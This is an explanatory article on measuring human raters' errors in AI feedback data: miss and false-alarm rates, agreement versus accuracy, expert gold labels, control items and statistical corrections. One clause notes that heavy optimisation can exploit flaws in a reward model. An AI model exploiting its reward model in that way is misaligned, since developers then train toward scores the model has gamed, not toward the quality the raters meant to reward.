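# Estimating how human raters err, using expert-audited samples of their judgments

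## Human feedback and the ways it can be wrong

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge the models' responses. A worker might mark a response safe or unsafe, or pick the better of two responses to the same request. These judgments are usually called human feedback, and developers use them to train and test models. Some of the judgments are wrong, and the mistakes are often biased in one direction. Estimating rater error means finding out how often the judgments are wrong and in which direction. Usually experts re-check a sample, and statisticians use the results to estimate the errors in the rest.

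A *rater* is the person who judges, also called an "annotator" or "labeler" in research papers. An *item* is what the rater judges, which can be a single response, a whole conversation or a pair of responses.

### How judgments shape a model

The dominant way of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks its simplest form into four steps:

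1. Raters rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where more than one rater has judged an output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the results to train a *reward model*, a second model that can give any output a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

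The third step has a standard mathematical form, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which Liu, Shi and Sun set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Each response to a prompt x has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives A an 88% chance. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. It uses no other evidence of quality, so when a rater picks the worse response, that response's score goes up. In the fourth step, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, because heavy optimization can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization,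 a one-stage alternative, skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the raters' choices, so it depends on those choices just as much.

Developers also use this kind of judgment to train safety classifiers, models that screen content, on text that people have labeled safe or unsafe. Evaluation benchmarks score models against human ratings, which are treated as the truth. To measure safety, a developer may simply have raters judge thousands of responses and report the share they called unsafe. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, point out that all these uses assume the combined judgments are valid, and that researchers rarely test this assumption.

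Leading companies still use paid raters. Anthropic states in the system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical document released with them, that it hires workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Human judgment also informs methods in which AI systems do part of the judging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight "bottoms out in human judgement". Their own raters, voting in groups of three, answered 62.5% of 3,957 safety-relevant questions correctly.

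### Misses and false alarms

A judgment is an error if it differs from the item's *true label*. In practice, researchers use a *gold label* in place of the true label. This is a judgment that experts usually make under a stated policy and that others check. Not every disagreement involves an error. For example, the psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues recruited rated the same responses differently because they held different clinical philosophies.

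Where the choice is simply between safe and unsafe, three quantities matter:

- *Prevalence* (π) is the share of all items that are truly unsafe.
- The *miss rate* (m) is the share of truly unsafe items that raters call safe. Statisticians call 1 − m the sensitivity.
- The *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of truly safe items that raters call unsafe. Here 1 − f is the specificity.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 responses and one rater judges each. Of these responses, 5,000 are truly unsafe, a prevalence of 5%. The raters miss 30% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flag 4% of the safe ones.

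| | Raters report unsafe | Raters report safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Truly safe | 3,800 | 91,200 | 95,000 |
| Total | 7,300 | 92,700 | 100,000 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the *transition matrix*, the table of probabilities that lead from true labels to reported ones:

| True label | Reported unsafe | Reported safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1 − m = 0.70 | m = 0.30 |
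| Safe | f = 0.04 | 1 − f = 0.96 |

Each row adds up to 1. With more than two possible labels, the matrix has more rows and columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an item whose true label is i receives the label j. A single rater's matrix is usually called a *confusion matrix*. The general definition in *Dual T* (2020) allows these probabilities to differ from one item to the next, but many methods assume that they depend only on the true label.

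The raters in the example make 1,500 + 3,800 = 5,300 errors, an overall error rate of 5.3%. They report 7,300 unsafe responses, or 7.3%, where the truth is 5%. In symbols:

Overall error = πm + (1 − π)f = 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.053

Reported unsafe = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f = 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.073

The developer sees only the bottom row of the first table, which doesn't show that 1,500 of the 92,700 responses raters passed are unsafe, or that 52% of the flagged responses are safe.

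### Why the overall error rate is not enough

Raters who make very different errors from these could have the same overall error rate of 5.3%. A second pool might mislabel 5.3% of safe responses and 5.3% of unsafe ones. A rater who called every response safe without reading any would also have this error rate if 5.3% of the responses were unsafe.

| | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Overall error | Reported unsafe |
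|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the example | 1,500 | 3,800 | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Same error in both directions | 265 | 5,035 | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| Everything called safe | 5,000 | 0 | 5.0% | 0% |

The rater who reads nothing has the lowest overall error. The symmetric pool lets through fewer than a fifth as many unsafe responses as the raters in the example, so it is much better for filtering training data. Yet the share of responses it reports as unsafe is further from the true 5%, because safe responses are so numerous that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are missed unsafe responses. Equal error rates in the two directions therefore do not produce an unbiased count.

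The overall error rate also depends on how many of the responses are unsafe. If the same raters, with the same 30% miss rate and 4% false-alarm rate, judged a batch in which half the responses were unsafe, they would be wrong 17% of the time and would report 37% unsafe. They would understate the problem, though they overstated it in the earlier batch, because raters overstate the share of unsafe responses when the true share is below f / (m + f), about 12% here, and understate it when the true share is higher. A developer who measured only overall accuracy on one batch could not predict whether the raters would overstate or understate the problem on another.

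### Patterns of error

The two rates are averages over raters and items, so several quite different patterns of error can produce the same averages. *Error structure* is a general term for how errors vary by direction, by rater and by kind of item, and how far raters share them.

Symmetric errors harm training the least. If raters comparing two responses err equally often whichever one is better, and err less than half the time, the better response still wins most of the judgments. The errors weaken the signal, but collecting more judgments makes up for much of the loss.

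Errors that lean one way are harder to average out than random ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives two familiar examples. Longer answers look more helpful to raters, and a fluent wrong answer can beat a correct one. Suppose that raters pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, the reward model will learn to score the longer one about 0.4 points higher, and a million more judgments will only make that figure more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that independent errors centred on a stable target average out as data accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction survives, even if the raters err independently of one another. They hypothesise that the strain of stressful or distressing working conditions causes such a shift, and they propose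 tests for this, but the statistical argument does not depend on it.

Error rates can also vary by rater. If half the raters in a pool miss 10% of unsafe responses and the other half miss 50%, the average miss rate is 30%, assuming both halves see the same number of unsafe responses. Retraining or replacing the weaker half would help a great deal, but not in a pool where everyone misses 30%, because there is no weaker half. A single rater's error rate may also change over time. The textbook lists this drift among common sources of error and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies.

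The variation may instead lie in the items. Of the 5,000 unsafe responses, perhaps 3,000 are blatant and raters miss only 10% of them, while 2,000 are well disguised and raters miss 60%. The total is still 300 + 1,200 = 1,500 misses, the same as before. But the 30% average describes neither group, and a model trained on these labels would learn from wrong labels for most of the disguised responses.

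Finally, raters may share their errors, in the sense that they tend to go wrong on the same items. This matters most when a developer pays for several judgments per item and takes the majority. With three raters whose errors are independent, the majority misses an unsafe response when at least two of the three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If three raters err independently, a majority vote lowers the miss rate from 30% to 21.6% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to about 0.5%. If all three always err on the same responses, the vote is no more accurate than one rater, at three times the price. A vote can also be less accurate than one rater, as it is on the disguised responses. Raters misjudge each of these more often than not, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A very large panel would miss nearly all 2,000 disguised responses, while a single rater would miss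 1,500.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Checking raters against gold labels takes experts' time. Another common check, which takes less of their time, is to give some items to two or more raters and see how often they agree. The two checks measure different things. Coyne lists them as the two main ways developers validate human judgments.

Suppose 10 of 100 responses are unsafe. Five give dangerous instructions openly, and five hide them in fiction. Two raters each flag the five open ones and nothing else. They agree on all 100 responses but miss half of the unsafe ones. A second pair judges the same 100 responses. Each rater misses one unsafe response and flags two safe ones, and the two never err on the same response. They disagree on six responses, for 94% agreement, but each makes only three errors, compared with five for each rater in the first pair.

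Correcting for chance agreement does not solve the problem, because a less accurate pair of raters can still score higher. When one label is rare, two raters can agree most of the time even if they guess, so *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) treats Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, as a more conservative measure than raw accuracy. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The first pair scores 1, and the second, more accurate pair scores 0.69.

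Among the 100,000 responses, two raters who each have a 30% miss rate and a 4% false-alarm rate agree on 90.6% of responses, with a kappa of 0.31, if their errors are independent. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every response and their kappa is 1, but they are no more accurate. High agreement may mean that the raters are right or that they make the same mistakes, and the agreement figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

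Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, note that widely used datasets contain a non-negligible share of wrong labels despite high agreement among annotators. They recommend that experts inspect a random sample large enough to estimate the error rate. Such a check is an *audit*, in which someone draws a sample of items that raters have already judged and obtains a gold label for each.

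### The problem as the UK AI Security Institute states it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, treats "systematic human error" as a research problem in its own right in its *Cognitive Science* agenda. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, has invited researchers to apply for funding to work on it. The institute's list of reasons why people might put systematic error into a training signal includes limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds some specific distortions that psychologists have studied for decades. The proposal, whose lead organizer works at the institute, notes for example that an irrelevant alternative can shift a person's choice between two options, and that people often stop searching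 once they find something good enough.

In the institute's setting, an AI model produces text, code or actions, and human raters express preferences about them, perhaps with help from other AI systems. The model has more knowledge of the task than the raters do, so they tend to miss flaws in its outputs. For example, a rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run. Developers then use the raters' judgments to align the model. The problem is how to get a model whose outputs are good despite the raters' limits.

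Most of the approaches on the institute's list are ways of getting better judgments from raters, such as weighting judgments by confidence, pooling several people's answers or letting raters confer first. To test one of these approaches, a researcher needs to know how raters err with and without it, which requires some access to the right answers. The institute assumes that right answers exist, meaning that an output has a quality someone could know in theory, even if nobody can discern it immediately.

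## How gold labels are made, and how far to trust them

An audit compares raters' judgments with gold labels, so mistakes in the gold labels distort the measured error rates. Experts overlook things and disagree with one another, as raters do. Developers can reduce this distortion by making gold labels more carefully than ordinary ones.

### Making a gold label

A careful procedure has these steps:

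1. Write a policy that defines each label and covers borderline cases.
2. Draw a sample of items, and hide the raters' answers from the experts.
3. Have at least two experts label each item without consulting each other.
4. Where they differ, have them discuss the item or ask another expert to decide. This is called *adjudication*.
5. Let the experts mark an item "undecidable" if the policy does not settle it.
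6. Record the reason for each label.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They work for Spring Health, a mental health company, and needed expert labels to check the automated safety test it had developed for chatbots. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and AI-played users, some of whom were suicidal. Clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The rating form broke these dimensions into 30 specific items, so the researchers could trace a bad rating to a particular behavior.

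Three of the six clinicians rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had produced it. After every 30 conversations, the researchers measured agreement to catch any drift in standards. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings. They split two to one on 113, and the majority's rating became the reference. In the one three-way split, the researchers used the rating from the panel's psychologist. The psychologist dissented in only 7 of the two-to-one splits, so letting the psychologist decide every case would have changed 7 labels.

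A majority vote takes less time than discussion, but it can overrule the one expert who noticed a hidden flaw. Recording each expert's reasons helps, because an adjudicator who reads "the dose in the third paragraph is lethal" can check the dose, whatever the other experts thought.

Experts who see the rater's answer may defer to it. Suppose that in the running example they do so in a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Then 300 of the 1,500 missed responses get a gold label of safe, and 760 of the 3,800 false alarms get a gold label of unsafe. The apparent miss rate falls from 30% to 22%, and the apparent false-alarm rate from 4% to 3.2%. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, propose measuring this effect by showing earlier answers to one group of reviewers and hiding them from another. Where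 an experiment is impossible, they suggest comparing two groups before and after a change in procedure that affected only one of them. They do not report results from either test.

Their paper also demonstrates how to find weak spots in a policy by measuring agreement on each question separately. In their synthetic data, three reviewers answered questions about 1,528 products. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another. A question with agreement that low probably needs rewriting before anyone uses it to judge raters.

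### Error and reasonable disagreement

A rater and an expert can give different answers without either being careless. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of variation in ratings. People interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, and they must pick one option even when they consider more than one reasonable. Only the lapses of attention are errors in the ordinary sense.

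The forced choice can add many false errors to an audit. Suppose the developer adds 2,000 responses for which "safe" and "unsafe" are both reasonable, and the rater and expert each choose at random. They will differ on about 1,000 of these, and the audit will count each difference as a rater error. Guerdan and colleagues suggest either letting people select every answer they find reasonable or adding a "maybe" option. In a study of toxicity ratings, they compared their method of choosing an AI system to replace human raters with the usual one, which relies on forced choices. The system chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by theirs.

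An "undecidable" label serves the same purpose in an audit, but experts must use it sparingly, only for items that the policy leaves open. An item can be difficult without being open. If experts gave this label to all 2,000 of the disguised unsafe responses in the running example, only the blatant unsafe responses would remain, and the measured miss rate would be 10%. A developer should therefore report how many items experts labeled undecidable alongside the error rates.

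Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, call a question "partially subjective" if it has several correct answers but at least one wrong one. Many safety questions are like this. For example, clinicians may reasonably disagree about how warmly a chatbot should address a suicidal user, but all of them would call it unsafe for the chatbot to supply a suicide method. An audit can count clear mistakes like that one even where it cannot rank the acceptable responses.

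Jafari and colleagues object that some safety questions have no single right answer for experts to find. In their study, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Agreement was poor on all eight. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, reserving high marks for those that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second gave a 4.

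Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion would not settle this, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a considered clinical philosophy. One of the three said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Stanford (2026), summarizing the research, urges developers to use expert disagreement in training models rather than average it away. Raters can also disagree along demographic lines, as they do in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings.

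A gold label defines error relative to a policy. The lenient psychiatrist's high marks are errors if the policy requires an explicit reminder, and the strict psychiatrist's low marks are errors if a referral to professional help is enough. A developer has to choose one of these policies anyway, because the chatbot will either give the reminder or not. The rubric used by Bentley and colleagues includes such a choice, since it counts leaving out the reminder as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm.

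Their clinicians also agreed with one another far more than the psychiatrists did. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.77 for the clinicians and 0.15 for the psychiatrists. The more specific rubric probably explains part of the gap, but three other things could also have raised agreement. The clinicians all worked for one company, they chose among a few broad categories, and the form automatically marked four of the five dimensions "not relevant" when a conversation contained no sign of risk.

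This reply does not show that the chosen policy is good. If experts defend two different policies, a developer can make gold labels and calculate error rates under each. If raters miss about 30% of unsafe responses under both, the dispute hardly matters for the audit. If they miss 10% under one and 50% under the other, the miss rate depends mainly on the choice of policy, and retraining the raters will not change that.

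### Audits, control items and planted flaws

A developer can obtain gold labels by labeling a sample of finished work, slipping items with known answers into a rater's queue, or making items that contain a known flaw. The same raters can appear to have quite different error rates depending on the method.

An audit of finished work measures the mistakes raters make under ordinary conditions. If the sample is random, easy and hard items appear in their natural proportions. But a random sample of 1,000 responses from the running example would contain only about 50 unsafe ones, so the experts would spend most of their time confirming that safe responses are safe. The results also come too late to correct raters while they work. And an audit can reveal only the flaws that experts notice, so it can't be used for questions that no expert can answer.

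*Control items* give faster results. Jin and colleagues describe two main uses for them on crowdsourcing platforms, as an entry quiz and as hidden checks during the work. If a worker does badly on the hidden checks, platforms typically discard all of that worker's answers and pay others to redo the work.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good control item looks like the ordinary items and has an answer that is certain. To find such items among pairs of responses, they used a reward model to pick the pairs where it was most confident which response people would prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then screen the candidates.

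In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these realistic controls with obvious ones, such as an instruction to select the first option. For each kind, they split the annotators into those who got every control right and those who got at least one wrong, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining items. The gap was wider with the realistic controls, so these identified careful annotators better.

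Controls whose answers are certain make it easy to tell which raters are paying attention, but they tend to be easier than the average item. If all the unsafe controls in the running example resembled the blatant responses, raters would miss 10% of them, though they miss 30% of unsafe responses overall. Controls chosen by a reward model may also have wrong gold labels. For example, if the model has learned the raters' bias toward long answers, it may confidently pick pairs where the longer response is worse and label that response as better.

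Raters may also recognize the controls. A developer with a small set has to reuse it, and raters can tell each other what they have seen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that pools what a group of workers has seen and flags likely controls. It worked even against program-generated controls. They found that workers who used it spent more time on the flagged items but did not neglect the others, so the quality of their work rose overall. The controls would still give a misleading measurement. If raters in the running example recognized half of the unsafe controls and got all of those right, their apparent miss rate would be 15%.

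Control items are harder to recognize when the developer replaces them often. The developer can also compare a rater's errors on controls with their errors in a blind audit. If the rater does much better on the controls than on audited items of similar difficulty, the controls have probably leaked.

Raters may adjust their effort to the test even without recognizing any controls. Liu and colleagues model a worker who earns a bonus for passing a check and who finds careful work tiring. As the check becomes more precise, the worker can save effort by staying just above the pass mark. The developer therefore learns from a pass that the rater met the standard, but learns little about how far the rater exceeded it.

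### Showing raters the answers

Some developers show raters the correct answer as soon as they respond, a practice called *visible gold*. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) tested it in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* on workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. Average accuracy was 73.7 without feedback and 75.5 with it, on a scale where 100 means that every box exactly matches the correct one. A later version, which varied how often workers were tested and tied warnings and bonuses to their results, improved on the original baseline by 7.5%.

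None of the other methods Hettiachchi and colleagues compared in the first round improved accuracy, including paying more for crowded images and splitting images into smaller tasks. Accuracy fell to 55.6 when workers took turns adding to one another's boxes. The researchers suggest that some workers mistook this for a checking job and marked unfinished images as complete. Experts who review a rater's answer could make the same mistake, which is another reason to hide that answer from them.

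The results concern visible faces, and the researchers left out images with ambiguous faces, such as those of statues. Feedback on a disputed safety policy may work less well. The researchers also cite earlier work in which the choice of training examples biased workers' later answers. Similarly, a rater who receives feedback only on open threats might start to overlook veiled ones.

Visible gold also changes the error rate that a developer may be trying to measure. Feedback may make the rater more careful, so that earlier errors no longer describe the rater's work. The rater has also seen the answer, so the same item cannot test that rater again. A developer who uses visible gold for training needs a separate, hidden set for measurement.

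### Making items with known flaws

To plant a flaw, someone takes a sound response, adds a specific fault such as a dangerous drug dose or a security hole in a program, and records where it is. Experts then only have to confirm that the fault is real and matters under the policy, which is easier than finding it unaided. The method is useful for rare or well-hidden flaws because a random audit would find few of them.

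Planted flaws measure how often raters notice flaws of that kind. To measure false alarms too, the developer must include unaltered responses and check that those are sound. Asking raters to point to the problem also helps, because a rater may flag an altered response for an unrelated reason and get credit for a flaw they never noticed.

The miss rate measured on planted flaws depends on how those flaws compare with natural ones. Suppose half of the planted flaws are as blatant as those in the 3,000 blatant responses in the running example, and half are as well disguised as those in the 2,000 disguised ones. Raters miss 10% of the blatant flaws and 60% of the disguised ones, so the measured miss rate is 35%. Weighting the two rates by the natural mix, 60% blatant and 40% disguised, gives the true rate of 30%. But the developer usually has to audit real responses to learn the natural mix.

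An item may also lack the property its maker intended. Bentley and colleagues assigned each simulated user a level of suicide risk and a degree of openness about it. Clinicians who read the conversations gave mixed ratings of how well these traits came across and how realistic the users seemed. If the researchers had used the assigned risk levels as gold labels without asking clinicians, some of those labels would probably have been wrong.

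### What imperfect gold does to the estimates

Even a small error rate in the gold labels can greatly distort the measured miss rate. Suppose the experts in the running example recognize every unsafe response but wrongly call 1% of safe ones unsafe. That adds 950 safe responses to the 5,000 unsafe ones. If the experts' errors are independent of the raters', the raters correctly call 96% of the 950 safe, which is 912 responses. The audit counts all 912 as misses:

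Apparent miss rate = (1,500 + 912) / (5,000 + 950) = 40.5%

The raters' miss rate appears to have risen by a third, although the raters have not changed. The distortion is large because safe responses are so common. If half the responses were unsafe, the same 1% error in the gold labels would raise the apparent miss rate only to 30.7%.

In general, let a be the share of safe items that gold wrongly calls unsafe and b the share of unsafe items that gold wrongly calls safe. If gold errors and rater errors are independent among items with the same true label, then:

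Apparent miss rate = [π(1 − b)m + (1 − π)a(1 − f)] / [π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a]

When experts and raters make the same mistakes, the distortion can go the other way:

| Errors in the gold labels | Gold-unsafe responses | Of these, raters called safe | Apparent miss rate | Apparent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 4.0% |
| 950 safe called unsafe, independently of raters | 5,950 | 2,412 | 40.5% | 4.0% |
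| 950 safe called unsafe, all also flagged by raters | 5,950 | 1,500 | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| 500 unsafe called safe, independently of raters | 4,500 | 1,350 | 30% | 4.3% |
| 500 unsafe called safe, all also missed by raters | 4,500 | 1,000 | 22.2% | 4.0% |

The case in the last row could happen in practice, because the same disguised responses may deceive both experts and raters. If the experts miss the same errors as the raters, the audit overstates the raters' accuracy, and this can't be detected from the audit's results.

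### Repeated gold labels

Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) warns that gold data must be reliable and is sometimes impossible to obtain. Repeating the labels is a simple check on reliability. In a random audit of 1,000 responses from the running example, experts who wrongly flag 1% of safe responses would call about 60 responses unsafe, and about 10 of those would actually be safe. A second expert could recheck all 60 without seeing the first label. If the two experts' errors are independent and an item counts as unsafe only when both say so, the raters' apparent miss rate drops from 40.5% to 30.1%.

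If a second expert rechecks only the items where the rater and the gold label differ, the results can only shift in the rater's favor. The second expert may clear the rater of an error but will never see the mistakes that the rater and the first expert share. The second expert should therefore also check some items on which the rater and the first expert agreed, including some that both called safe.

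Repeated labels also give an idea of how often the experts err, but the disagreement rate alone doesn't show which kind of error they make. Suppose about 5% of responses are unsafe and two experts err independently. They will disagree on about 1.9% of all responses if each wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and misses nothing, or if each misses 25% of unsafe responses and never raises a false alarm. These two cases affect the audit very differently. Adjudicating the disputed items, with the experts' reasons at hand, can distinguish them.

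### Models that let gold err

A statistical model can use gold labels without treating them as certain. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, describe gold standards as "often biased and almost always noisy". In one of their datasets, five dentists examined thousands of X-rays for early tooth decay. The dentists agreed surprisingly little and differed widely in how many cases they reported, so using any one of them as the gold standard would have made the other four look wrong much of the time. Han and colleagues treat the true label as unknown and estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, along with each item's difficulty. In such a model, an expert is another rater, usually a more accurate one.

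The running example shows how this corrects the count. The experts call 2,412 responses unsafe that the raters called safe, and 1,500 of these are truly unsafe. Each of the 2,412 therefore has a 62% chance of being unsafe, so the model counts it as 0.62 of a miss. When the experts and raters both call a response unsafe, the chance is 98.9%. Adding up these fractions gives 1,500 misses among 5,000 unsafe responses, which matches the true miss rate of 30%.

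The correction needs good estimates of how often the experts err, from repeated labels or other overlapping judgments. It also assumes that experts and raters err independently. Han and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing for item difficulty, so that everyone can be more likely to err on a hard item. But if a flaw is so well hidden that nearly all experts and raters call the response safe, the model will usually classify it as safe.

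## From audited judgments to error rates and corrected totals

Suppose experts pick 1,000 of the 100,000 responses in the running example at random and give each one a gold label. Assume for now that the gold labels are correct and that the sample happens to mirror the full set exactly. Comparing the gold labels with the raters' reports gives four counts:

| Gold label | Raters reported unsafe | Raters reported safe | Total |
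|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Safe | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

Dividing each row by its total gives an estimate of the transition matrix. The miss rate is 15/50 = 30% and the false-alarm rate is 38/950 = 4%. The same method works with more than two labels. If experts find n_i items whose true label is i, and raters gave n_ij of them the label j, then the estimated entry in row i and column j is n_ij / n_i.

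A different random 1,000 would give somewhat different counts, so each rate needs a confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is usually called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation. For the miss rate, the 95% interval runs from the rate at which 15 or more misses among 50 unsafe responses would occur 2.5% of the time to the rate at which 15 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

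| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 15 of 50 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 38 of 950 | 4% | 2.8% to 5.4% |
| Prevalence | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

The experts labeled 1,000 responses, but only the 50 unsafe ones provide information about misses, which is why the interval for the miss rate is so wide. Planning an audit mostly means narrowing that interval. An exact interval also guards against overconfidence when an audit finds no misses. With 0 misses among 50 unsafe responses, its upper limit is still 7.1%.

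### Auditing only what raters flagged

Many organizations send experts only the items that raters flagged, because someone has to decide what to do about those anyway. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that measuring a medical test's error rates usually requires confirming both diseased and healthy subjects, but that in practice doctors, too, mostly confirm only the positive results.

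In the running example, this kind of audit would show that 35 of every 73 flags are right, or 48%. That figure comes from dividing a column of the table, where the error rates come from dividing the rows. It reveals nothing about the unsafe responses that raters passed. If 48% of the 7,300 flags are right, raters caught 3,500 unsafe responses, and that is compatible with almost any miss rate:

| Unsafe responses missed | Total unsafe | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
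|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 | 0% | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 5,000 | 30% | 4.0% |
| 3,500 | 7,000 | 50% | 4.1% |
| 10,500 | 14,000 | 75% | 4.4% |

When unsafe responses are rare, the false-alarm rate barely depends on how many of them the raters missed, because nearly all responses are safe either way. An audit of flags therefore estimates the false-alarm rate fairly well but leaves the miss rate very uncertain.

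The 48% is also a poor measure of the raters. If they made errors at the same rates on a batch in which half the responses were unsafe, 95% of their flags would be right.

### Audits that sample some items more heavily

A developer can audit flagged responses more heavily and still estimate the miss rate, as long as experts also check some of the responses that raters passed. Suppose the experts check 500 of each. They should expect to find about 240 unsafe responses among the flagged 500 and about 8 among the passed 500. Pooling these counts would give a miss rate of 8/248, or about 3%, a tenth of the true figure.

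The remedy is to weight each audited item by the number of items it stands for. A flagged response had a 500 in 7,300 chance of selection, so it stands for 14.6 responses. A passed one had a 500 in 92,700 chance, so it stands for 185.4. In general, if item i had probability p_i of entering the audit, its weight is w_i = 1/p_i, and:

Miss rate = (sum of w_i over unsafe items that raters passed) / (sum of w_i over all unsafe items)

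False-alarm rate = (sum of w_i over safe items that raters flagged) / (sum of w_i over all safe items)

In the example, the misses sum to about 1,500 and the catches to about 3,500, which gives the correct 30%. But each miss found among the passed responses now counts for 185, so finding 4 of them instead of 8 would lower the estimate to about 17%. The simple exact interval doesn't apply to a ratio of weighted sums, so a common substitute is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the audited items, with replacement, and records how much the estimate varies across them.

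Pinterest weights its samples in this way to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a model's risk score. In three policy areas, the resulting samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples selected by views alone. A different AI model labels the items. People then check a random part of the same sample, and Pinterest uses the same weights to estimate the AI model's error rates, because a conveniently chosen test set could misstate them.

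Their simulations also show that sampling can favor high-risk items too heavily. When they raised the risk score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated the result. The system also gives every item some chance of selection, however low its score, because weighting can't make up for items that had no chance of being selected.

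### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once a developer knows the error rates, simple algebra turns the share of responses that raters reported as unsafe into an estimate of the share that really are. Write R for the reported share, which is π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f, as before. Rearranging gives:

R = f + π(1 − m − f)

π = (R − f) / (1 − m − f)

With the figures from the example:

π = (0.073 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.04) = 0.033 / 0.66 = 0.05

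If every response were safe, the raters would still flag 4%. Each percentage point of truly unsafe responses adds 0.66 points to the flagged rate. Subtracting 4 points from the reported 7.3% and dividing by 0.66 gives the true rate of 5%. With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations, which the developer solves by inverting the transition matrix.

Rogan and Gladen derived this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. The denominator, 1 − m − f, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a rater who flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. At 0 the correction fails, because the reported share is the same whatever the true share is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI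 judge that flagged nothing in one set of tests, and concludes that no reweighting of the judge's output could recover the true rate of defects.

When unsafe responses are rare, the corrected figure depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the miss rate. If the developer in the example wrongly put the false-alarm rate at 5%, the corrected prevalence would fall from 5% to 3.5%. Wrongly putting the miss rate at 40% would raise the corrected prevalence only to 5.9%, though that mistake is ten times as large. In a more extreme case from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of all flags are false.

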